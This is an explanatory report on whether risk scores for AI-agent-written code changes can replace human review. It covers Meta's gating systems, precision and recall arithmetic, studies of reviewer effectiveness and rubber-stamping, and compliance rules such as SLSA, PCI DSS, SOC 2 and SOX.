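# Can automated risk scoring of AI-generated changes replace human code review?

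## How a code change is reviewed, scored and merged

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. The change can be to code or configuration. GitHub, the code-hosting site, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. People used to write nearly all changes. AI agents now write and submit a large share of them with little or no step-by-step human direction, and many teams receive more changes than their members can read. Some teams have responded by using a risk score, which is a number or label estimating how likely a change is to cause harm after it merges. If the score is low enough, the change merges without human review. Engineers disagree about whether the score can replace that review.

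### From the agent's first edit to production

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete a function that nothing in the program seems to use any more. The agent works on a copy of the code, away from the live system. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), the Copilot agent has its own cloud environment, where it can edit the code, run the project's tests and its linter (a program that checks for style errors and common mistakes), and then push the result. Meta's similar tool, RACER, works from prewritten prompts for particular jobs, including removing unused code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RACER generates the change in a sandbox, runs verification steps, submits the change, and tries again if a build or test fails. At the time of the study, RACER was landing (Meta's word for merging)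 about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them with no human revisions.

Once a change is submitted, other people can see it as a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. The project's automated tests then run on it. On GitHub, the scripts that run the tests do not start on Copilot's changes until someone presses a button, because those scripts may have access to passwords and other secrets that a bad edit could expose. GitHub acknowledges in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) that the wait delays test results, and administrators have been able to switch off the approval requirement since March 2026.

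A human reviewer then reads the comparison, comments, and either approves the change or asks for another version, which the agent can produce. For the deleted function, a clean test run is limited evidence of safety, because tests exercise only the paths that somebody thought to test. A reviewer who knows the system might remember that a nightly billing job looks the function up by name, which a search of the code can miss. If a project requires approvals, the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* prevent the engineer who set the agent to work from supplying one, so another reviewer must approve the change. Software can now be that other reviewer if administrators turn on the option described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

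After approval, the change merges and the new version goes out in stages. A canary release sends it first to a small share of machines or users while engineers watch logs and error rates. If the billing job fails, they roll the running system back to the previous version and merge a revert, a second change that undoes the first. If the damage is serious enough to record and investigate, it becomes an incident, which Meta calls a SEV. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions for a SEV: a core function breaks with no workaround, many customers send critical reports of the same fault, or there is an important problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing.

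Staged release and reverts limit the damage from some mistakes, which is much of the appeal of merging changes without human review. But reverting the code does not recall a wrong invoice or a leaked password.

### Where the score and the gate go

A risk score can be used at several points in this sequence, but it is most useful after the change is written and before anyone reads it. Meta's Diff Risk Score uses the edited code and facts about it to estimate how likely the change is to cause a production incident (Meta, 2025). Deleting one unused function should lower the estimate because the edit is small. The estimate should rise if the same file caused an incident last year or belongs to a critical service. Abreu and colleagues list both facts about the file among the inputs to an earlier version of the model.

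An automated rule called a gate compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. Gates usually include fixed rules as well. For example, the gate that Adams and colleagues describe excludes code subject to financial-reporting controls, whatever its score. With a gate in place, the deleted function can take one of three routes.

A code change can merge without a human reviewer if its risk score falls below a threshold and it passes the automated checks. Some changes now merge this way under Meta's RADAR system.

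If a change's risk score is too high or a rule excludes it, the change joins the ordinary queue for human review, perhaps with a warning attached.

The gate can also block the change. Meta has done this during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when engineers are scarce, usage is high and the company limits what can be merged. According to Abreu and colleagues, an engineer whose change is blocked can rework it until the score drops, wait for the freeze to end, or ask managers for an exception. A person therefore usually still makes a decision after a block.

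Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles. A threshold of P50 lets through the 50% of changes with the lowest scores, and P5 lets through the lowest 5%. This makes the number of automatic merges easy to predict, but a percentile only ranks changes against each other and doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of harm. If every change became twice as dangerous, P50 would still let through half of them.

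### Base rate, recall and precision

How well a gate works depends on three quantities that people often confuse. The base rate is the share of all changes that cause the harm in question. Recall is the share of harmful changes that the score flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful.

Engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, have published figures that make a convenient example. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, found that about 5% of the changes sent to production led to a recorded incident. Their preferred model reached a recall of 0.788 and a precision of 0.926. Scaled to 1,000 changes and rounded, that gives:

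| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 947 | 958 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of every 1,000 changes, 50 are harmful. Risk scoring flags 42 changes, of which 39 are harmful (93% precision), and misses the other 11 harmful ones (78% recall). These results come from a test on 2,980 past changes, only 149 of them harmful, so a live system could do noticeably better or worse.

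Overall accuracy would be a poor guide here, because a score that never flagged anything would be correct for 950 of every 1,000 changes and miss all 50 that it should have flagged.

Recall alone can also mislead. Kurup and colleagues gave the same job directly to a general-purpose language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six labelled examples to learn from. Its recall was almost the same, at 0.779, but its precision was only 0.157. At the scale used in the table, it would catch the same 39 harmful changes but flag about 248 in total, so people would have to review about 209 harmless ones. The model is old by the standards of late 2026, but it is still true that when harm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

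The second row is the relevant one for a team that wants to stop reading some changes. Of the 958 unflagged changes, 11 are harmful, or about 1.1%, compared with 5% of all changes. Skipping review of the unflagged changes is therefore much safer than skipping the same number at random, but it would still lead to 11 incidents. Neither recall nor precision gives the 1.1% rate directly, because it also depends on the base rate.

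The share of changes that cause harm varies enormously with the codebase and with what counts as harm. In one organisation within Meta, over about three months of 2023, Abreu and colleagues counted 305 changes that caused a severe incident out of 181,052, or 0.17%. Flagging the riskiest 10% of changes with their best model would have caught 42.3% of those incidents, at a precision of roughly 0.7%, or about 140 flagged changes for each harmful one. Flagging the riskiest half would have caught 88.5%, leaving some 35 harmful changes among the approximately 90,000 that were not flagged.

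Those 305 changes had already been through Meta's normal process, including peer review, so 0.17% is the rate of harm with review in place. Past incident records cannot show what the rate would be without review, because they omit the faults that reviewers caught before the merge.

### Why teams are asking now

The growing volume of code puts pressure on review. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines of code per human-landed diff (a change merged by a person) rose 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer per month rose 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the second increase to agents. Together, these increases imply roughly three times as many lines per developer, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same set of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. Adams and colleagues do not say by how much, but they mention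 large groups with thousands of reviews pending.

The trend is also visible outside Meta, which is unusual in having both strong reasons to automate and the staff to do it. By GitHub's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests on the site in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. They drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number.

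Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine run by volunteers, had about 300 pull requests open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who reviews for the project, says the problem arises because creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing it. Opening one used to take real work, he writes, which was some evidence that the author cared about the result.

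*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev poll in which 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the poll. A larger survey, with 2,590 respondents at one multinational software company, appears in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026). It found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. That could mean the tools do not help much, or that the most overloaded teams are the most likely to use them. When a person must still read an AI reviewer's comments, the change still has to wait for that person. A gate lets some changes merge without that wait, which is why the idea attracts teams that already have AI review.

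### What "replace" can mean

People who argue over whether a score can replace review are often defending different claims.

The most ambitious claim is that automation can replace human review of every change. Murphy-Hill describes this as one of two extreme futures that engineers imagine, with agents merging everything themselves; in the other, people stay firmly in the process. Under full replacement, the gate can no longer send a flagged change to a human reviewer. It can only block the change or return it to the agent, so false alarms keep good work from shipping instead of only wasting reviewers' time. Evidence for this claim would have to cover the hardest and most dangerous changes, where a single missed fault does the most harm. It would also have to show that something else supplies what reviewers contribute besides catching faults.

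A narrower claim is that a score can replace review for a low-risk subset of changes while people review the rest. This is Meta's position, and Adams and colleagues explicitly disclaim any attempt to replace code review broadly. Testing this claim requires comparing the harm caused by unreviewed changes below the risk threshold with the harm the same kind of changes would have caused if reviewed. Showing that they do less damage than the changes people still review is weak evidence, because the gate picked them for being safe. Performance on the riskiest changes hardly matters to this claim, provided that the gate reliably keeps them out of the subset.

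The most modest claim is that a score can only direct reviewers' attention, while a person still reviews every change. Kurup and colleagues intend their model for this kind of use. It flags changes for engineers and does not block deployments on its own. Because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary second look, which does less harm than a missed fault, they prefer recall to precision. Under this system, a person would still have reviewed the 11 harmful changes in the table above that the model failed to flag, but a gate that merges unflagged changes would have merged them without human review.

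Meta has run an experiment on reviewers that provides evidence for the attention claim. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took the riskiest 5% of changes over five weeks, 15,794 in total, and randomly assigned about half to receive an extra reviewer and a warning that the author could bypass by giving a reason. Comments rose by 6.18%, and the share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk line rose by 9.56%, while the time from publication to landing grew by only 0.45%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. However, the experiment measured comments, abandoned changes and the score itself, and an author can lower a score without removing a fault. To show that the extra attention reduces failures, a trial would need to count incidents in both halves, and at a base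 rate as low as Meta's it would need a great many changes.

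## What human review is for and which rules require it

Code review began as a way to find faults. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described a formal procedure called inspection, in which a group met to read a program line by line. Most teams now use a lighter kind of review, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen when they have time. They still look for faults, but they also ask for clearer code, question whether the change is a good idea, learn how the system works and take some responsibility for the result. A risk score can take over part of the search for faults, but it is much less useful for the other purposes of review.

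### Finding faults

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got. Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Among the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as a forgotten corner case. Five of the 570 comments were about security.

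Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to reviewers' limited understanding of the code and the change. To find a subtle fault, a reviewer has to know what the surrounding code does and why the author is changing it. Many reviewers don't, so they comment on problems they can see without that knowledge. One senior developer described reviews in which a colleague had commented on formatting and missed security problems. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback.

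*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports similar figures, also from Microsoft. About 15% of comments indicated a possible defect, and at least half concerned maintainability. The paper is a short experience report that doesn't explain how the comments were classified, and its title overstates its findings.

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) asked 44 Google engineers about a change that each had recently put through review. Only two said that the comments had found a bug. At that rate, review would find roughly 900 bugs a day across the 20,000 or so changes that Google's engineers were merging each working day. Two answers are far too few to support such an estimate, but review could still prevent many bugs across the company even if it found none in most engineers' changes.

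A score could in principle separate the changes that probably contain a fault from those that probably don't, which is the only part of this job that a gate requires. A person or another tool still has to find any fault in a change that the gate stops.

### How many faults reviewers catch

To compare a risk score with a human reviewer, a team would need to know the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful changes the reviewer would have stopped. A team can't calculate this from comment counts. If 15% of a reviewer's comments are about defects, the reviewer could be catching nearly all the defects or hardly any, depending on how many there were.

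An older estimate is that reviews catch 60% of defects. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) attributes it to Barry Boehm and Victor Basili, and the programming blog Entropic Thoughts takes a similar figure from a 2003 book. The blog also cites a rate of about one defect found every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, as long as the reviewer reads fewer than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. A 1,000-line change would take more than three hours at that speed. Few people with a queue of agent-written changes can read so slowly, so 60% is probably too high for them.

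McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, approached the question from the other end, by counting faults that got through. They studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and the imaging and graphics libraries VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the proportion of changes that had gone through review with the number of defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their counts for the two Qt releases work out as follows:

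| Release | Fully reviewed components with a defect | Other components with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |

McIntosh and colleagues found that in Qt 5.1.0, components with gaps in their review were three times as likely to have a defect. In Qt 5.0.0, the difference was small and not statistically significant. But when they used a regression to control for other factors, such as past defects and the number of occasional authors, the results nearly reversed. Review coverage helped to explain defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. A real effect should be more consistent than this, unless it depends heavily on how people review.

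Software quality may well depend on how changes are reviewed. McIntosh and colleagues found that components with more changes approved without discussion had more defects in all three releases where they could test this. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), also linked quality to the reviewers' expertise. These are correlations, and some have an obvious alternative explanation. Qt's least-reviewed components included a serial-port module that developers had started in an experimental area with lax rules, and experimental code is likely to have more defects regardless of who reviews it.

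A team that knew what share of harmful changes its reviewers catch could estimate the harm that past incident records leave out. If reviewers catch a share *c* of harmful changes and *N* get past them, then *N*/(1 − *c*) would get through without review. The lower-scoring half of Meta's 2023 changes contained about 35 harmful ones that got past review. Merging that half unread would have led to about 44 incidents if reviewers were catching 20% of harmful changes, about 88 if they were catching 60%, and about 350 if they were catching 90%.

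A team might accept the first of those outcomes and would refuse the last, but the published research doesn't show which to expect. The calculation also requires the catch rate specifically for low-scoring changes. That rate could be higher than average, because small changes are easier to read, or lower, because reviewers who expect no trouble look less closely.

### Making the code easier to maintain

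Most of what reviewers find would never cause an incident. Mäntylä and Lassenius observed nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software, which produced 388 findings, and examined 23 student reviews, which produced 371. About 75% of the findings did not affect the program's visible behavior. They were problems such as misleading names, duplicated code and misplaced functions, which make a program harder to understand and change. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar 75:25 split in more than 1,400 changes that two open-source projects made during review.

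The split is fairly credible because it appears in such different settings, but it depends on what happens before review. The developers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had already tested their code, which removed some functional faults before review. When agents run the tests and repair their own failures, an even larger share of what reviewers find should concern maintainability.

Ignoring these findings can slow later work. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers worked on two systems that did the same thing. They took 28% longer to add features and 36% longer to fix errors in the system with the worse structure. Such delays matter far more for a product that the team will maintain for ten years than for a script it will throw away next month.

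A score trained on incidents would miss nearly all of this, because a badly named function does not cause an outage. A score could in principle help if a team trained it on later effects, such as how much rework each change led to. But other automated tools are a more direct substitute, since they can point to the problem and often fix it. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about a study of seven open-source projects, reports that tools could accurately detect 38% of review defects. The share is probably higher now that language models can also comment on code.

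### Deciding whether the change should exist

Before asking whether a change works, a reviewer can ask whether anyone should make it. evnm's *Code review is dead, long live code review* calls this design oversight, which it says includes knowing when to do nothing and finding a simpler way around the problem. A risk score cannot supply that judgment, even in principle, because it measures whether a change is safe to merge, and a feature that nobody needs may be safe.

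Edward Yang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, makes the broader case in the blog post *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025) that review is mainly how a team keeps a shared idea of what its software should do. Language models tend to write overly defensive code, with checks for situations that the rest of the system already rules out. A coding agent could remove those checks, but Yang comments on them because the engineer who submitted the change evidently saw nothing wrong with them, and the two need to agree about what the system guarantees.

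Yang's example shows a problem with merging by score. An unnecessary check rarely causes an incident, so it would get a low score and pass the gate, and so would dozens of similar checks.

The opposing argument is that most changes to a mature codebase involve no design decisions that people need to agree on. Engineers settled the important questions years ago, and now only need to verify that a dependency update or a small fix does what it should. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a similar position. *20 posts tagged “code-review”* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which they call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. They oppose reviewing everything but still want people for higher-level questions.

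Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, adds that teams shipped software for decades without line-by-line review, but those teams had written the software themselves, which weakens the evidence. Sadowski and colleagues' survey at Google offers better support. The engineers least satisfied with review had changed one word or two lines, or had needed the change only to trigger another process. Over 10% of Google's changes modified a single line.

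Yang's position leaves more room for this than it first seems to. Where two engineers already agree about the system, Yang would have the author and the agent fix mechanical problems without involving a reviewer. In a later post, *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, Yang suggests investing in verifiers where people don't care about understanding the code. The remaining disagreement is over how many changes involve a design decision, and whether a gate can identify them. The size of a change is a poor guide, because one edited line in a settings file can reverse a choice that took a team weeks to make.

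### Spreading knowledge

Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs. Sadowski and colleagues learned this by interviewing one of the company's first employees, who had introduced the practice. Review also meant that more than one person knew each part of the system, so knowledge was more likely to stay when someone left.

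Google's logs fit that account, showing that over time engineers see clearly more files by editing and reviewing than by editing alone. Engineers in their first year receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which suggests that reviewers do some teaching. At Microsoft, all but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees brought up learning unprompted, although only 8% of surveyed programmers ranked it first. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* describes this learning as a side effect of programmers reading each other's changes, which is one reason teams may not notice when it stops.

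A score cannot provide these benefits, because people learn the system by reading changes, and the purpose of the gate is to spare them that reading. The loss is greater when an agent wrote the change, because there is no human author who at least understands it, and if it merges unread, possibly nobody does. However, review has become less valuable for teaching, because comments on an agent's code may never reach a junior engineer who could learn from them. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the blogger glyph goes further, arguing that review is a social activity, that language models are not social actors, and that teams therefore cannot rely on review to inspect their output.

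Automated merging may also make human review of the remaining changes less useful. Czerwonka and colleagues found that when reviewers were new to a part of the code, authors considered only 33% of their comments useful. By the reviewers' third review of the same part, this had risen to about 67%. If a gate merges all the easy changes to a component, its reviewers may first see that code when they have to review a dangerous change. Czerwonka and colleagues did not test this, and reviewers learn very little from a deleted function, so the effect could be small. A team could also have people read a sample of changes after they are merged.

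### Taking responsibility

A reviewer who approves a change puts a second person's name on it. If the change fails, colleagues know whom to ask, and knowing they may be asked gives reviewers a reason to look carefully. A risk score cannot replace this because nobody can question it about its reasons and it has no job to lose. Someone still has to be responsible for the change, and an automated gate makes it less clear who that is.

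Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* The respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited scope, an explanation, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after it merged. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, which found AI policies in 118 of them. Of those 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. An author who understands the change can meet a requirement for human involvement, so such a policy does not necessarily require an independent reviewer.

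### What the rules require

Of four sets of rules that software companies commonly face, only the top level of SLSA plainly requires people to review every change. An auditor may therefore accept a change without a human reviewer, although engineers sometimes assume otherwise.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering. Level 4 of its *Source* requirements requires two trusted people to review all changes to protected branches, the versions of the code that matter most. This is meant to stop any one person from adding malicious code. A low risk score can't replace this review, because an attacker who has taken over an engineer's account will try to make the change look harmless. An agent is not a person, so on a plain reading, an agent-written change needs two people to review it.

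The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card data to review their custom software, but the text that WithPCI reproduces allows manual review, automated review or a combination. Version 4.0.1 became the only active version at the end of 2024, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

A company needs a second reader only if it chooses manual review. Under requirement 6.2.3.1, as WithPCI reproduces it, someone other than the author who knows about secure coding must then review the change, and management must approve it before release. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* explains that "management" can mean anyone with formal accountability for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so manual review takes three people.

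The automated route may take fewer, but it doesn't let a company merge on a risk score alone. The review has to look for security vulnerabilities, and a score that estimates the chance of an outage doesn't. WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1* also calls for testing, a record of the security impact, and documented approval "by authorized parties" for every change in production. The wording is less clear on whether an authorised person could approve a whole class of routine changes in advance, so a company would need to settle that with its assessor before turning on a gate.

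SOC 2 leaves still more to the company. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion on the controls a service provider uses to protect its customers' data, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The change management criterion calls for the company to authorise, test, approve and document changes, but it doesn't prescribe peer review. The auditor also tests whether the company follows the controls it has described. If those controls require a second person to approve every change, each automatic merge violates them. Before allowing automatic merges, the company would have to rewrite the control, and it would then have to produce evidence that the gate works as newly described.

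The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, or SOX, does not mention code review either. It applies to companies with shares listed in the United States, and its section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. For software that feeds the accounts, auditors generally expect separation of duties, meaning that a developer cannot both write a change and put it into production alone. A second person's approval is the usual way to show this, though the statute lets the company choose its controls. The auditors' expectation is probably why Meta's gate excludes code that feeds the accounts.

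When a rule or a company's own control requires a second person, it can be unclear whether an engineer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result counts as the author or as an independent reviewer. GitHub's approval rules treat that engineer as the author. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The rate of independent review for agents' work was either above or below the human rate, depending on how they classified that developer.

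None of these rules makes a specific engineer accountable when a gate merges a bad change that nobody approved. SOX comes closest, because it requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's financial reports. They cannot delegate that duty to a model, but they are far removed from individual code changes, such as the deleted function that broke the billing job. Within an engineering team, responsibility could fall on the engineer who started the agent, the owner of the component, or whoever chose the threshold, and each could reasonably blame the other two. The payment-card rules already let a company make one person formally accountable for releases. A team that merges by score could similarly name one person to approve the threshold, with the authority to lower it and accountability for the changes the gate lets through.

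## How often human approval is a formality

Requiring an approval does not ensure that anyone reads the change. An engineer with thirty agent-written changes in the queue can approve them all without reading them, and the log will still record thirty approvals. A risk score has to match review as people practise it, which may be much less careful than company policy describes. Logs can't show how much less careful, because approving a change without reading it often leaves the same record as reviewing it well. Experiments in which researchers plant faults in code are more informative, though they have their own biases.

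### What rubber-stamping looks like in a log

Rubber-stamping means approving a change without examining it. The approval typically comes soon after the request and has no comments. Three kinds of genuine review can produce the same pattern.

Some changes need only a quick check, such as an agent's one-line fix to a misspelling in an error message. A long, careful review can end without comments because the reviewer found nothing wrong. And if two engineers have already gone through a change together at one screen, they have little left to write when one of them approves it.

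Researchers who work from logs usually can't tell whether a reviewer who approved a change without commenting had read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because it had no way to recognise a silent approval. The same problem affects the count that Vercel, a web hosting company, published of its own comment-free approvals.

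A comment doesn't prove that the reviewer paid attention to the change either. Duma and colleagues treated any human comment as direct review unless it was a command to an agent or another automated tool, so "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" both count.

When a reviewer leaves no comments, it can mean they missed something. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some left no comments even on the buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. A team could adopt the same rule, but it would then get comments from people who hadn't read the change.

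### How often people review AI-written changes

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation. These figures include no comparison with human-written changes, so they don't show whether people review agents' work less often than each other's.

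For that comparison, Duma and colleagues used only the repositories where their data contained both kinds:

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| With any human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human comments that were commands to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

Within the same repositories, AI-written changes were slightly more likely than human-written changes to have a review and about equally likely to involve a person. About 74% of the remaining 23,980 AI-written changes, which came from other repositories, had no recorded review. The 61% figure therefore depends heavily on which repositories the agents worked in, and does not show that reviewers treat an agent's change differently from a colleague's.

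About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. The commenter may have read the change carefully before giving such an instruction, or may not have read it at all.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used a measure closer to approval. They calculated the share of merged pull requests that had a formal review from someone other than the author within eight weeks. A formal review on GitHub can be an approval with no comments, which is one reason their rates are much higher than Duma and colleagues'. They studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI.

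From October 2025 to June 2026, people reviewed about 80% of merged changes that had no detectable trace of AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The review rate for changes with such a trace was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the first group also contains AI-written changes.

The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of changes. Suppose one project has 90 core contributors and merges 100 AI-written changes, 90 of them reviewed. Another has 10 core contributors and merges 400, 240 of them reviewed. Pooling the changes gives a review rate of 66%, because the second project supplies most of them. Weighting by core contributors gives 87%, because most of them work on the first project.

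In June 2026 the pooled review rates were 71.2% for AI-written changes and 78.8% for the rest, while the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. The pooled gap therefore comes mainly from repositories that merge many AI-written changes for each contributor. The changes merged without a recorded review still matter to anyone who runs the code, but a team can't infer from the gap that its own reviewers are more likely to skip a change because an agent wrote it.

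Butler and colleagues' experiment also suggests that AI authorship in itself matters little to reviewers. They randomly labelled each piece of code as written with or without AI, and by a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code higher when it was labelled as a very senior engineer's work. Nearly all participants used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not hold where AI is less familiar.

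In Bodkin and colleagues' data, the 42 accounts they call fleet operators have the lowest review rates. An account qualified by merging at least 300 changes in any one quarter, whether or not it used AI, so the group is not limited to people running many agents. The pooled review rate for these accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024, then fell below 30% and was about 20% by June 2026. Part of that decline comes from a change in which repositories the data cover, since the group's quarterly median was 40% in repositories that were active throughout the study.

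Reviewers are also commenting less per line of code. On reviewed changes with no AI trace, human comments fell from 3.96 per 1,000 lines in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. Much of the drop is because the changes got longer. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with an AI trace also averaged 1.1 comments in June, but they were about 770 lines long. The line counts include generated files, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

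Leaving out the high-volume accounts, nearly four in five merged changes had a human review, but 20–26% had a human comment on any line. More than half therefore had a human review but no human line comments. Many of the rubber-stamp approvals are probably in this group, but nobody has measured what share of the group they make up.

### How many planted faults reviewers find

Three experiments give some idea of what people catch when they do read the code. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines with one of two security faults, either a textbook SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input, or a failure to reject negative numbers. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two other security faults and told some of their 150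 participants to look for security problems. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, had 106 participants review a five-file change with two ordinary bugs. One faulty file came first and the other last, and the order was swapped for some participants.

| Planted fault | Condition | Reviewers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No hint | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Negative number accepted | No hint | 14 of 66 (21%) |
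| Sensitive data in an error message | No hint | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Sensitive data in an error message | Told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Obsolete password protection | No hint | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Obsolete password protection | Told to look for security problems | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Unhandled corner case | In first file | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Unhandled corner case | In last file | 18 of 50 (36%) |
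| Missing "break" statement | In first file | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Missing "break" statement | In last file | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Across these results, reviewers who had no hint found between 3% and 65% of the faults, depending largely on how familiar the fault was. In the 2021 experiment, 60 of the 146 participants still missed the vulnerability in their code after the researchers told them it contained one and let them look again.

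Telling reviewers to concentrate on security made the biggest difference, raising detection of the leaked data from 3% to 46%. Adding a security checklist brought no further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change. Some reviewers who had no security instruction said afterwards that such faults weren't their responsibility, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Reviewers may look less carefully when they believe other checks exist, and teams with gates run many other checks.

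File order had a less consistent effect. Moving the corner-case bug to the last file reduced the odds of finding it by 64%, but the difference for the missing "break" was small enough to be chance. Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet most thought position had not affected what they found.

These figures could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The participants didn't know the code, and a reviewer who did might have caught more. But the researchers also removed people who appeared not to have tried. Fregnan and colleagues, for example, dropped anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Many approvals in a busy team's log would meet both conditions. Even after the exclusions, 30 of the 106 remaining participants found neither bug.

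Evidence on whether smaller changes improve code review is mixed. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) gave 14 people a single change that mixed a new feature with a reorganisation of existing code, and gave another 14 the same work as two separate changes. The second group raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes.

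Project records show that reviewers pay less attention to each file in larger changes. For *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each extra file was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. If that rate compounds, the odds would be about 60% lower with ten extra files. Files with comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, but reviewers may comment most on the files that look most troublesome, so this isn't good evidence that comments are useless.

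None of these experiments varied how many other changes a reviewer had waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) lists reviewer fatigue and over-trust in AI as subjects that still need controlled study. It is plausible that reviewers get worse as the queue of AI-written changes grows, but the evidence is mainly engineers' accounts and logs like those of Bodkin and colleagues.

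### When a machine's verdict comes first

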